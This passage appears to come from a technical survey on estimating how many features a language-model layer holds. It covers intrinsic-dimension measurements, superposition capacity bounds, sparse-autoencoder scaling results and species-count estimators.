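More recent measurements found a peak of roughly the same size. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) applied two estimators to six smaller language models and found a peak in the middle layers of all six.

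| Model | Width | Peak ID, TwoNN | Peak ID, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

Mabrok stresses that the TwoNN peak changes little as the width more than doubles, whereas the ceiling on linear counts rises with width. But the maximum-likelihood peaks are 20% to 40% higher and rise somewhat more with model size. Each estimate uses only about 1,800 vectors, many of which are not independent because they come from the same passages. The downward bias may also hide some of the difference between models.

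The estimate for a single model also depends on its inputs. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) gave models the same questions with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. The ID generally rose with up to about five to ten examples, then levelled off or fell. After further training on the task, the models gave more correct answers than the originals did with examples in the prompt, but generally had a lower ID.

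### What the middle peak measures

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on what these estimates mean. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that whether nouns or prepositions had the higher ID in Qwen3-8B depended on the sample. With more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, noun vectors had the higher ID in nearly every layer, as one might expect from the greater variety of things that nouns mean. When the sample was changed to 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, preposition vectors had the higher ID.

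To find out why, Osman and colleagues built sets of 10,000 text samples, each ending in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from one to 10,000. Vectors for the same noun tend to cluster together. With 100 nouns and 100 samples of each, a vector has 99 neighbours that share its noun. If GRIDE compares the 32nd neighbour with the 64th, both can come from that cluster, and the result measures how one noun's vector varies with context. If it compares the 128th with the 256th, both must come from other nouns, and the result measures how nouns differ. In all eight models they tested, the switch between these two regimes occurred where this arithmetic predicts.

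The middle peak appeared in both regimes, so it isn't just a product of the choice of words. The late layers showed a second, sharper peak only when the neighbourhood size was at the switching point, and the researchers consider it an artefact. The same effect could contribute to the late peak that Cheng and colleagues saw, because their sequences ended on whatever word came twentieth, so common words would have formed large clusters.

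Schulte and Rügamer raise the more basic objection that the true ID cannot rise from one layer to the next. Almost every component of a neural network is Lipschitz, meaning that it can stretch the distance between two vectors by at most a fixed factor, L. Points within a distance r of a given point before the layer are therefore within L × r of it afterwards. ID measures how quickly the share of nearby points falls as the distance shrinks, and a limited stretch can't make it fall faster. A layer can therefore turn a sheet into a line but not into a solid. The argument also holds when the data form many separate pieces. Yet nearly every study reports that ID rises in the early layers.

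For language models, the exact intrinsic dimension (ID) is even less informative. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible inputs form a list of separate items, and each layer maps them to a list of separate points, which has an ID of zero.

Schulte and Rügamer traced the measured rise in ID to changes in the distances between vectors. In the early layers of three language models, vectors for different prompts moved apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If two distances of 10 and 11 become 20 and 21, their ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.05 and the estimated ID roughly doubles. They also found that the entropy of the eigenvalues, from which effective rank is computed, rose and fell across the layers much as the ID estimates did. The ID profile may therefore largely reflect how evenly variance is spread across linear directions, which the linear counts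 measure more directly.

The estimates are still meaningful, because they come from neighbourhoods of finite size, whereas the theorem concerns infinitely small ones. A ribbon a metre long and a millimetre wide has an ID of two, but points scattered along it a centimetre apart will look like a line. If a layer stretches the ribbon to a metre wide, the true ID is still two, but the estimate rises from one to two. The middle peak could therefore be a real increase in the number of soft directions in Facco and colleagues' sense. Even so, it wouldn't show that the middle layers had gained any features, because they might only have amplified existing differences.

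### Active features and local dimension

Even a perfect estimate of a layer's ID would not be enough to determine how many features the layer has. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an input with three active features produces a weighted sum of three feature directions. Changing the strengths of those features moves the vector within a flat, three-dimensional piece of the space. An input with a different set of three active features produces a vector in a different piece. With 1,000 features and three active at a time, there are about 166 million such pieces, each with at most three dimensions.

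If at most k features are active on any input, the activation vectors lie on a union of pieces with at most k dimensions each, so the intrinsic dimension (ID) is at most k. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) ranks the relevant quantities from smallest to largest: active features, neurons, features and possible combinations of features. ID belongs at the small end of this list. Adding features to a layer adds pieces but doesn't raise the dimension of any piece unless more features are active at once.

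In the coloured shapes example from the first section, the layer has six features. Every input has one colour and one shape, so if the strength of each feature can vary, only two strengths can change near any given point, and the ID is 2. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the layer would have 200 features, but the ID would still be 2.

The limit is higher if some features need more than one coordinate. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) models an activation vector as a sum of a few features, each of which may have several dimensions. The ID can then be as high as the combined dimensions of the active features, which may exceed k. It still depends on the features that are active together, not on the total number of features.

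A measured ID is also not a reliable estimate of k. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had up to about 300 active latents per token, compared with IDs of roughly 10 to 30 in the language models above. The models differ, and latents are not necessarily features, but two effects can produce such a gap. Two features whose strengths always rise and fall together add only one dimension between them, and the shortage of samples lowers the estimate further. The estimate can also be above k, because with 166 million pieces and 10,000 samples, most points have no neighbour on their own piece, so the estimator compares points on different pieces.

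Suppose a layer has a feature for "the user intends harm", and training removes it. The number of features, M, falls by one, and some of the pieces disappear. As long as other inputs still activate as many features at once as before, the intrinsic dimension at a typical point stays the same.

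## How many features a layer could hold

Researchers can also put an upper bound on M, the number of features, by calculating how many would fit in a layer of width d. The calculation needs only the layer's width, the number of features active at once (k), and a standard for how accurately each feature must be readable, so it can be done without activations. The bound depends heavily on that standard, and for the same layer it can be lower than d or have dozens of digits.

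### Nearly perpendicular directions

The overlap between two feature directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the amount that one feature, when on at strength 1, interferes with the reading of the other. A layer with d dimensions can hold only d directions with no overlap, but many more fit if a small overlap, μ, is acceptable.

Random directions are enough to show this, by a standard argument that Garg and colleagues also use. Give each direction d entries, and toss a coin to make each entry +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two such directions is then the average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of this kind, puts the chance of an overlap larger than μ, positive or negative, at no more than 2e^(−dμ²/2). M directions form fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is less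 than M²e^(−dμ²/2). If that number is 1 or less, at least one set of coin tosses must produce M directions with no overlap above μ. Solving for M gives

M = e^(dμ²/4)

For a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions at a permitted overlap of μ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10^17 at μ = 0.2. Doubling μ quadruples the exponent, which raises the count to the fourth power. At μ = 0.05 the formula gives 13, which is uninformative because 4,096 perpendicular directions already fit.

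The formula guarantees that at least this many directions fit, and a careful arrangement may fit more. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, gives a minimum overlap instead. Among M directions in d dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((M − d)/(d(M − 1))) or more. For 8,192 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.011. But the bound never rises above 1/√d, or 0.016 here, however many directions there are, so it places no limit on M when an overlap of 0.05 is allowed.

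### Interference that adds up

Small overlaps matter more when several features are on. If k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, their interference can shift a reading by up to kμ. To keep every reading within a tolerance ε whichever k features are on, this arrangement needs μ to be at most ε/k. For on-off features, a tolerance just under ½ is enough, because a cutoff at ½ then separates on from off. With five active features, μ is about 0.1 and the guarantee is still about 28,000 features, but with ten, μ is 0.05 and the guarantee is no longer useful.

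The required width is d = 4k² ln M/ε². Adding features takes little extra width, because d grows only with the logarithm of M, but activating more of them at once takes much more, because d grows with the square of k. A layer with 100 million features, of which 100 are active on any input, would need a width of about 3 million, compared with a few thousand in real models.

### Representation without accessibility

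A layer might need less width if its features were arranged or read differently. Garg and colleagues separate these possibilities by splitting the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation requires only that activation vectors are weighted sums of feature directions, while linear accessibility also requires that a linear probe can recover each feature's value.

In a layer with one neuron, the activation can be enough to work out which features are on, even when a cutoff can't detect each feature. Suppose four on-off features add 1, 2, 4 and 8 to the neuron's activation. Every combination produces a different total, so anyone who knows these weights can work out from a total of 13 that the features worth 8, 4 and 1 are on. But the feature worth 4 is on for totals of 4 to 7, off for 8 to 11, and on for 12 to 15, so no single cutoff can separate the totals where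 it is on from those where it is off.

With unlimited precision, one neuron could store any number of features in this way. Finite precision sets a limit, but a very high one. If each of a layer's 4,096 activations is a 16-bit number, the layer has 65,536 bits, which is enough to distinguish every possible set of 100 active features even if there were far more features than atoms in the observable universe.

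Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives a more practical result. With suitable feature directions, a width of order k log(M/k) is enough to exactly recover any set of feature values in which at most k are active. The decoder finds the feature values that reproduce the activation vector with the smallest sum of absolute values. This works better than separate probes because it solves for all the features together. For instance, a linear probe for "wolf" can't correct a weak reading caused by interference from "dog", but the decoder can leave "wolf" out if "dog" already accounts for the vector.

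Garg and colleagues bounded the width a layer needs to represent M features when the decoder must be linear. They required every reading to be within ε of the feature's true value for every input with at most k active features. A width of order k² log M is enough, and a width of at least order (k²/log k) × log(M/k) is necessary.

| Type of decoding | Width, up to a constant | With k = 100 and M = 100 million |
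|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | k log(M/k) | 1,400 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(M/k) | 30,000 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log M | 184,000 |

The last column leaves out the constants, so it shows only how the requirements scale. For the random arrangement above, the constant is 4/ε², or 16, which is how 184,000 becomes 3 million. Shi and colleagues give the lower bound only for tolerances below ½ and for k growing no faster than the logarithm of M. The theorem itself requires M to exceed 5k³/ε², which is 20 million in this example but 540 million with 300 active features, so it doesn't cover 300 active features out of, say, 34 million.

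The random construction already described proves that k² log M is enough. The lower bound is harder to prove, because a feature's probe need not point in the same direction as the feature. Suppose "cat" raises only the first of two neurons, while "happy" raises both equally. The two directions are only 45 degrees apart, but subtracting the second activation from the first gives exactly the value of "cat", and the second activation alone gives "happy". Garg and colleagues show that all the feature directions can be nearly identical if the probes are chosen well and can be long enough. Proving that some feature directions must overlap would therefore not prove the lower bound.

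The argument instead uses an M-by-M table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. The diagonal entries, which are the probes' responses to their own features, must be close to 1. Every response passes through the same d activations, so the table's rank is at most d. Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, then, any group of about M/(4k) features must include a pair with interference above ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about how many links a network must have, implies that such pairs are common enough for at least one probe to respond this strongly to 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so turning on the corresponding k features shifts the probe's reading by more than ε even though its own feature is off.

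Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't avoid the problem. Neither step can reverse the order of two readings, so if an input without the feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, no cutoff will classify both correctly. A ReLU corrected the readings for the three-spoked arrangement in the first section, but only when a single feature was on.

### Typical inputs

The quadratic scaling comes from requiring success on every input, including those where all the interference has the same sign. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) requires success only with high probability. It first fixes which k features are on, then draws all the feature directions at random. Some contributions to a reading are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel. The typical error is about √(k/d), much smaller than the k/√d they would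 produce if they all had the same sign.

Without noise, Vompa's result is that all M readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

The width now grows with k instead of k². The probability is an average over random directions, so for any given mix of inputs with at most k active features, at least one fixed arrangement of directions fails on at most a fraction δ of the inputs. The table applies both guarantees to a layer of width 4,096, with ε = ½ and δ = 1%.

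| Active features | Features guaranteed for every input | Features guaranteed with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28,000 | 10^42 |
| 10 | No gain over 4,096 | 9 × 10^19 |
| 20 | No gain | 660 million |
| 30 | No gain | 130,000 |
| 40 | No gain | No gain |

The estimate therefore depends far more on k than on anything else, and nobody knows k for a real model. With 100 active features out of 100 million, the formula gives a required width of 19,000. At a width of 4,096, the typical interference would be about 0.16, and roughly 69,000 inactive features would have readouts above ½ by chance, compared with the 100 that are active. The nonlinear requirement was a width on the order of 1,400, so the layer might well hold all of these features without making them linearly accessible.

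Vompa points out that sparse autoencoders face the linear limit because their standard encoders compute each latent with a single weighted sum. Vompa tested alternatives on one layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, by replacing its activations with reconstructions that used up to 32 latents. The standard encoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. An encoder that picked latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next, raised it by 0.041. But another encoder, which refined all its choices together 16 times, raised it by 0.132. These results suggest that a single weighted sum misses some usable structure, but they don't show how many features it misses. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative because the theorem assumes random, evenly spread directions.

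The constant in such formulas also depends on what counts as success. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out the exact constants for the harder task of reading from a layer, for every possible pair of features, whether both are on. When k is very small compared with M, the width needed is between 2k ln M and 16k ln M. The lower figure uses the best possible cutoff and requires only that all the outputs are correct with a probability approaching 1. The higher figure uses a cutoff halfway between the two answers and requires the average number of errors to approach zero. This error requirement is stricter because the outputs share the same readings, so one rare failure can produce many errors together. If the higher constant allows M features at a given width, the lower one allows M^8.

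### Capacity estimates for real models

Applying the packing argument to a real model requires a value for μ. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) estimated it from token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Guha computed the cosine between every pair of embeddings and set μ at the mean plus two standard deviations. The idea was that most pairs of unrelated tokens have cosines below this threshold, while related pairs, such as "cat" and "cats", have cosines above it.

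To find out how many directions fit at a given μ, Guha started with random vectors and adjusted them by gradient descent to reduce their largest overlap. This helped considerably. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, Guha's fitted curves put the largest overlap at about 0.025 after optimisation, compared with 0.088 for random vectors. The simplest formula that fitted the optimised vectors was

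M = d × e^(dμ²/1.293)

Guha's published estimates use a version with four fitted constants. The last column below applies the simple formula to the same models.

| Model | Width | Estimated μ | Guha's estimate | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 6.4 million | 69 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million | 2.2 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million | 1.9 billion |
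| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 1.2 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^31 |

Both formulas fit the optimised vectors well, with average errors of 5% and 8%, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 50 for Llama 2 7B and 750,000 for Llama 3.1 405B. Guha never optimised more than 32,000 vectors, so every figure in the last two columns is an extrapolation. Small changes in μ also change the estimates enormously. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, but the first has an estimated capacity nearly 200 million times larger. Guha accepts that the absolute values are unreliable and recommends using them to compare models, but the gap between the two 70B models makes those comparisons doubtful too.

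A more basic problem is that the two halves of the method use different standards. The packing formula requires every pair of directions to overlap by no more than μ, but a threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations normally leaves a few percent of pairs above it. Llama 2's 32,000 tokens form about 512 million pairs, so millions of them probably exceed the threshold. The overlaps between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/64, which puts their threshold at 0.031 for any number of vectors. The threshold for Llama 2 7B's embeddings is 0.065, about twice as high. A set of 32,000 random vectors would therefore pass the same test easily, which undercuts Guha's argument that training must pack directions more tightly than chance. Guha bases that argument on a formula fitted to random vectors, which allows only 277 directions at an overlap of 0.065, while the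 vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

Embeddings may also be a poor stand-in for features. Guha calls the link between them a hypothesis, and the method can't give an estimate for 14 of the 45 models studied because their embeddings overlap too much. Garg and colleagues' result about nearly identical directions is another reason for caution, since features can overlap heavily and still be readable with suitable probes.

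### Room and use

A network also has to compute its features, which can take far more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Storing M features, by comparison, can take as few as log M neurons. For 4,096 neurons, the computing limit is about 2 million features, again leaving out a constant.

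That limit is lower than most of the storage figures, but it isn't a general ceiling on M. Shi and colleagues explain that it applies to a fixed-depth network design that must be able to carry out any task in a large family, depending on its weights. A single task may need far fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a network that uses only about M^(2/3) neurons to compute, for every pair of M sparse features, whether both are on. Each neuron checks whether at least two features in a random subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both "question" and "dogs" then shows, approximately, whether a text is a question about dogs.

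The same idea makes it harder to infer what the network uses from what a layer could hold. Shi and colleagues report that all these pairs can already be read from suitable one-layer networks with random weights, which were never trained to compute any of them. The next layer also can't use every stored feature separately, because, as Garg and colleagues note, a next layer with d₂ neurons computes only d₂ weighted sums of the activations, however many features can be read from them.

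The bounds show that a layer with 4,096 dimensions has ample room for a million features if few enough are active at once, so its width is not a reason to assume a low count. But this room depends on the layer's width, which training doesn't change, so the bounds can't be used to estimate how many features a trained layer represents.

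## What a larger dictionary finds

Researchers can get closer to M, the true number of features, by training sparse autoencoders of increasing size m on activation vectors from the same layer. For each dictionary, they track how well it rebuilds the vectors, how many of its latents are alive (activate at least once on a test sample), and how many concepts from a known list have a latent of their own.

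So far, none of the three measures has levelled off in a way that lets us determine M, the number of features in the layer. If a layer had five million features, one might expect all three to level off at around five million latents. In the simplest model of how dictionaries grow, we can't determine M from the error until the dictionary is already larger than M.

### Error and dictionary size

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known measurement of how error falls as dictionaries grow. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), they trained dictionaries of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4. The largest had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Their autoencoders keep the k largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, so all dictionaries in a comparison use the same number of latents per token.

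Large dictionaries tend to have many dead latents, up to 90% in some tests. The researchers reduced this to 7% in the largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Shi and colleagues point out that a low share of dead latents shows that the dictionary is in use, but not that its latents match the model's features.

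Gao and colleagues express error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average vector, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the guess. With 32 active latents, their fitted formula works out as

error = 1.49 × m^(−0.163) + 0.199

| Dictionary size, m | Part that shrinks with m | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
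| 1 trillion (extrapolated) | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the part of the error that shrinks by 11%, and halving that part takes about 70 times as many latents. These proportions are the same at a thousand latents as at a billion, so the curve has no bend that might show where the features run out. The constant, 0.199, doesn't give an end point either, because it is a level of error that the curve approaches but doesn't reach with any finite dictionary.

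Gao and colleagues were not sure there would be a constant at all, and suggested that it might come from unstructured noise in the activations. The constant also depends on the set-up, and their formula gives 0.177 with 128 active latents. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, fitted a similar formula to 96 training runs on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 latents with 32 active per token. This formula implies that even an unlimited dictionary with unlimited data would explain only 76.0% of the variance. But a different type of autoencoder, with only 32,000 latents but about 100 active per token, explained 76.3% at the same layer.

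Error can fall without the dictionary finding more features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly with one latent per token, by having a latent at every point in the space. We would learn nothing about the structure of the activations from such a dictionary. Because its error would be zero, the fitted constant can't be a true limit for dictionaries in general, although it is a good description of the sizes they tested.

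How quickly error falls may also depend on the shape of the activation cloud. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 844 published dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, the largest with about a million latents. Larger dictionaries helped less in layers where the cloud was more curved and had a higher intrinsic dimension. These properties usually rise and fall together in real models, so the researchers also built 150 artificial clouds where they could vary each separately. Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how quickly error fell, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. Dictionaries rebuilt the flat clouds almost exactly.

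The evidence from the real models is weaker because most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, and the larger dictionaries had different amounts of training. A slowly falling curve could mean either that a layer has many rare features or that it has fewer features with more complicated shapes.

### Where the latents go

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model of what an autoencoder does with extra latents. They first assume that every feature is either on or off. They number the features from most common to rarest and assume that the prevalence of feature i, the share of tokens on which it is active, is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), where α is positive.

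A feature without a latent adds error every time it appears. Giving it one latent removes that error, apart from a small sparsity penalty. The best use of m latents is therefore to cover the m most common features. The remaining error is the total prevalence of the uncovered features, which is proportional to m^(−α). This reproduces the power law, and in this case the number of latents equals the number of features found.

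Under the same model, the error curve can't determine M. If the list of features stops at M, the remaining error is proportional to m^(−α) − M^(−α). The second term doesn't change as the dictionary grows, and neither does the error from noise, so a fitted curve combines them into a single constant. The GPT-4 formula above is therefore equally consistent with infinitely many features and a noise level of 0.199, a trillion features and a noise level of 0.216, or a billion features and a noise level of 0.250. All three combinations predict the same error for every dictionary of up to a billion latents.

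Some features may lie on a circle, as the days of the week do in some models, or on curved surfaces with more dimensions, rather than being simply on or off. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the training loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until there were dozens, each covering a shorter arc. A large dictionary might therefore use its extra latents to cover common curved features more finely instead of finding rare ones.

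To see when this happens, suppose that the error on each feature falls as c^(−β), where c is the number of latents that cover it. In the best allocation, adding a latent to any feature would reduce the total error by the same amount, so c is proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to m. If β is smaller, common features take up most of the latents, and the number found grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only 25 times as many features.

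A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature curved and all the others on-off, with α = 0.5 and β much smaller. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents went to the curved one.

A β of 0.05 roughly reproduces these numbers. With 97 million latents already on the curved feature, one more reduces its error by about 2 × 10^(−10) of the original amount. The three-millionth feature is about 2 × 10^(−10) times as common as the first, so a latent for it would reduce the total error by about the same amount. A latent for any rarer feature would reduce the error less than another latent on the curved feature would.

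Researchers can't detect this from the error curve, because it follows a power law in both cases. The exponent is α in the good case and β in the bad one, but a researcher who measures 0.163 can't tell whether it is α or β.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in the bad case. On the surfaces of artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and on some higher-dimensional spheres the improvement continued to at least 10,000 latents. But when they let the points vary in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's strength varied, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. Real features probably vary in strength, which is the best reason to think the problem may be small in practice.

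The value of α is just as uncertain. Researchers can rank a dictionary's latents by how often they activate, but this gives the prevalence of features only if each latent matches one feature. In two dictionaries for a Gemma 2 model, Michaud and colleagues found that prevalence fell with rank i roughly as i^(−0.57) and i^(−0.74) over the middle of the ranking. They concluded that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula prevalence falls as i^(−(1 + α)), which would make α negative over that range.

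In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found steeper exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 in three other dictionaries for the same model, which gives an α between 0 and 0.2. Prevalence fell even faster among the rarest latents, but a sample of 100,000 tokens is too small to reliably measure latents that activate less than once in that many tokens. If β is about 0.05, these measurements are compatible with either case.

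### Known concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

A more direct test is to check whether a dictionary has latents for concepts the model is known to have. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 with their three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The share of dead latents rose steeply with dictionary size, so the largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones.

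| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

Some of the latents counted as dead may only have been rare. A latent that activates on average once every 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of never activating in the researchers' sample of 10 million.

To search for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of what activated it. A person then judged whether any explanation gave the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responded to. For example, "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify, and "mid-20th-century physicists" would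 not. The method can miss a latent that ranks below fifth or has a poor explanation.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They concluded that the model has many more features than they had found.

The missing concepts were mostly rarer. The researchers searched for between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and estimated how common each was by counting its name in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. This count was imperfect for words such as "lead", which usually doesn't refer to the metal. Common elements almost always had a latent, while the rarest did not. Larger dictionaries had latents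 for rarer concepts.

In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. With 12 million alive latents, for example, the concept needed to appear a little less than once in 12 million tokens. The curves of this chance against concept frequency nearly coincided for the three dictionaries when frequency was multiplied by the number of alive latents.

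Zipf's law may explain this. Under this law, an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common item in a collection is about a hundredth as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary covers concepts in order of frequency, then doubling the number of alive latents should halve the frequency of the rarest concept it covers. The result therefore fits Michaud and colleagues' view that latents go to the most common features first.

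This result doesn't show whether curved features are absorbing latents, however, because the threshold frequency falls at a similar rate either way. In the model, it falls as m^(−(1+α)) in the good case and as m^(−(1+β)) in the bad one, and both are close to 1/m when α and β are small.

It is also unclear whether the dictionaries' training data or Claude 3 Sonnet's matters, because the two were very similar. A rare element might lack a latent because the autoencoder saw too few examples of it, or because the model never formed a separate feature for it.

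### A dictionary with a billion latents

If the rule continues to hold, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. The dictionary would need nearly three billion latents in total if 65% were dead, or about 1.1 billion if 7% were dead, as in OpenAI's largest dictionary.

This extrapolates to more than 80 times the size of the largest dictionary in the study, and the result is sensitive to the exponent. If prevalence falls as i^(−1.2) instead of i^(−1), about 480 million alive latents would be enough. The 2026 studies by Koriagin and colleagues and by Zaher and colleagues used dictionaries of at most about a million latents and did not test the rule.

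Training such a dictionary would also take a lot of data. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if each feature has to appear a fixed number of times during training, the data needed should grow in proportion to the number of features. Koriagin and colleagues found almost exactly proportional growth for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained dictionaries repeatedly on stored sets of activation vectors and looked for the smallest set that worked nearly as well as the best one. That set contained 20 million vectors for a dictionary of 16,000 latents and 160 million for one of 128,000, or about 1,200 per latent.

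At that rate, a billion latents would need about 1.2 trillion different vectors, which would take up around 10 petabytes. The dictionary would have about 8 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as the model it describes. For GPT-4's dictionaries, the number of training tokens needed grew more slowly than the dictionary size, as m^0.65, but Gao and colleagues say that this trend must break at some point. Otherwise the average latent would eventually receive almost no training.

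A dictionary can reconstruct its training data well even if that data lacks some rare concepts. Adding data beyond 160 million vectors hardly improved the 128,000-latent dictionary, but a set of that size has an 85% chance of missing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Training on the same vectors again doesn't add the missing concept.

A concept can also be present in the rebuilt activations without having its own latent. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Giving every concept its own latent may therefore take more latents than representing them all. Some latents in a larger dictionary are also narrower versions of latents in a smaller one rather than new discoveries. Researchers call this feature splitting.

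### Estimating what hasn't appeared yet

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from the ones they have caught. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on another trip. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted later applied the same idea to Shakespeare, treating his known works as the sample and each different word as a species.

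The main clue is the number of species that appear only once. If a sample of 1,000 butterflies includes 30 such species, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 30/1,000, or 3%.

Unlike a butterfly, which belongs to one species, a token can have many active features. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, showed that the same formula still works. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it is absent from n tokens and then appears on the next one is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n tokens is np(1 − p)^(n−1), which is almost exactly n times as large when p is small. The expected number of new features on the next token is the sum of the first chance over all features, so it is about f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of features seen exactly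 once. Ayed and colleagues also proved that no other method's worst-case error shrinks at a faster rate as the sample grows.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It would be difficult because the method assumes that a collector recognises a new species the first time it turns up, whereas a trained dictionary has a fixed list of latents. A feature without a latent shows up only as reconstruction error or as activity in related latents. Counting the latents that activate exactly once could help estimate how many apparently dead latents are just rare, but it could never give a total larger than m.

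Researchers could instead treat each larger dictionary as a longer expedition. They would then need to distinguish new latents from versions of old ones. They would also need to be confident about the rarest latents, because a single false activation would count as a feature seen once. Templeton and colleagues found that latents respond less specifically when they are weakly active, so such false activations are a real concern.

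Sampling is also a problem because tokens from the same document are related, much as butterflies caught in the same clearing are. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, treats each group as one sample and allows any relationship between the species within it. But the worst-case squared error then grows with the square of the largest number of species in a group, and a long document could contain thousands of features.

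Even if researchers could recognise every feature perfectly, they still could not determine the total. Eriksson distinguishes between how many new species a further search will find and how many exist altogether, which is M. A simple formula estimates the total by dividing the number of species seen by 1 − f₁/n. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies it to the different meanings among a language model's answers to a question. For 100 species of butterfly among 1,000 specimens, with 30 species caught only once, the formula gives 100/0.97, or about 103. But it is accurate only if the unseen species are about as common, on average, as the ones already seen. If they are much rarer, there could be far more than three unseen species.

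This can fail badly for features. Suppose a sample of ten million tokens contains one million different features, 200,000 of which appear exactly once. If the network also has 40 million features that are each active once in a trillion tokens, they would add only about 400 to the 200,000. The number seen once would vary by about 450 by chance alone, so the sample would look the same with or without them.

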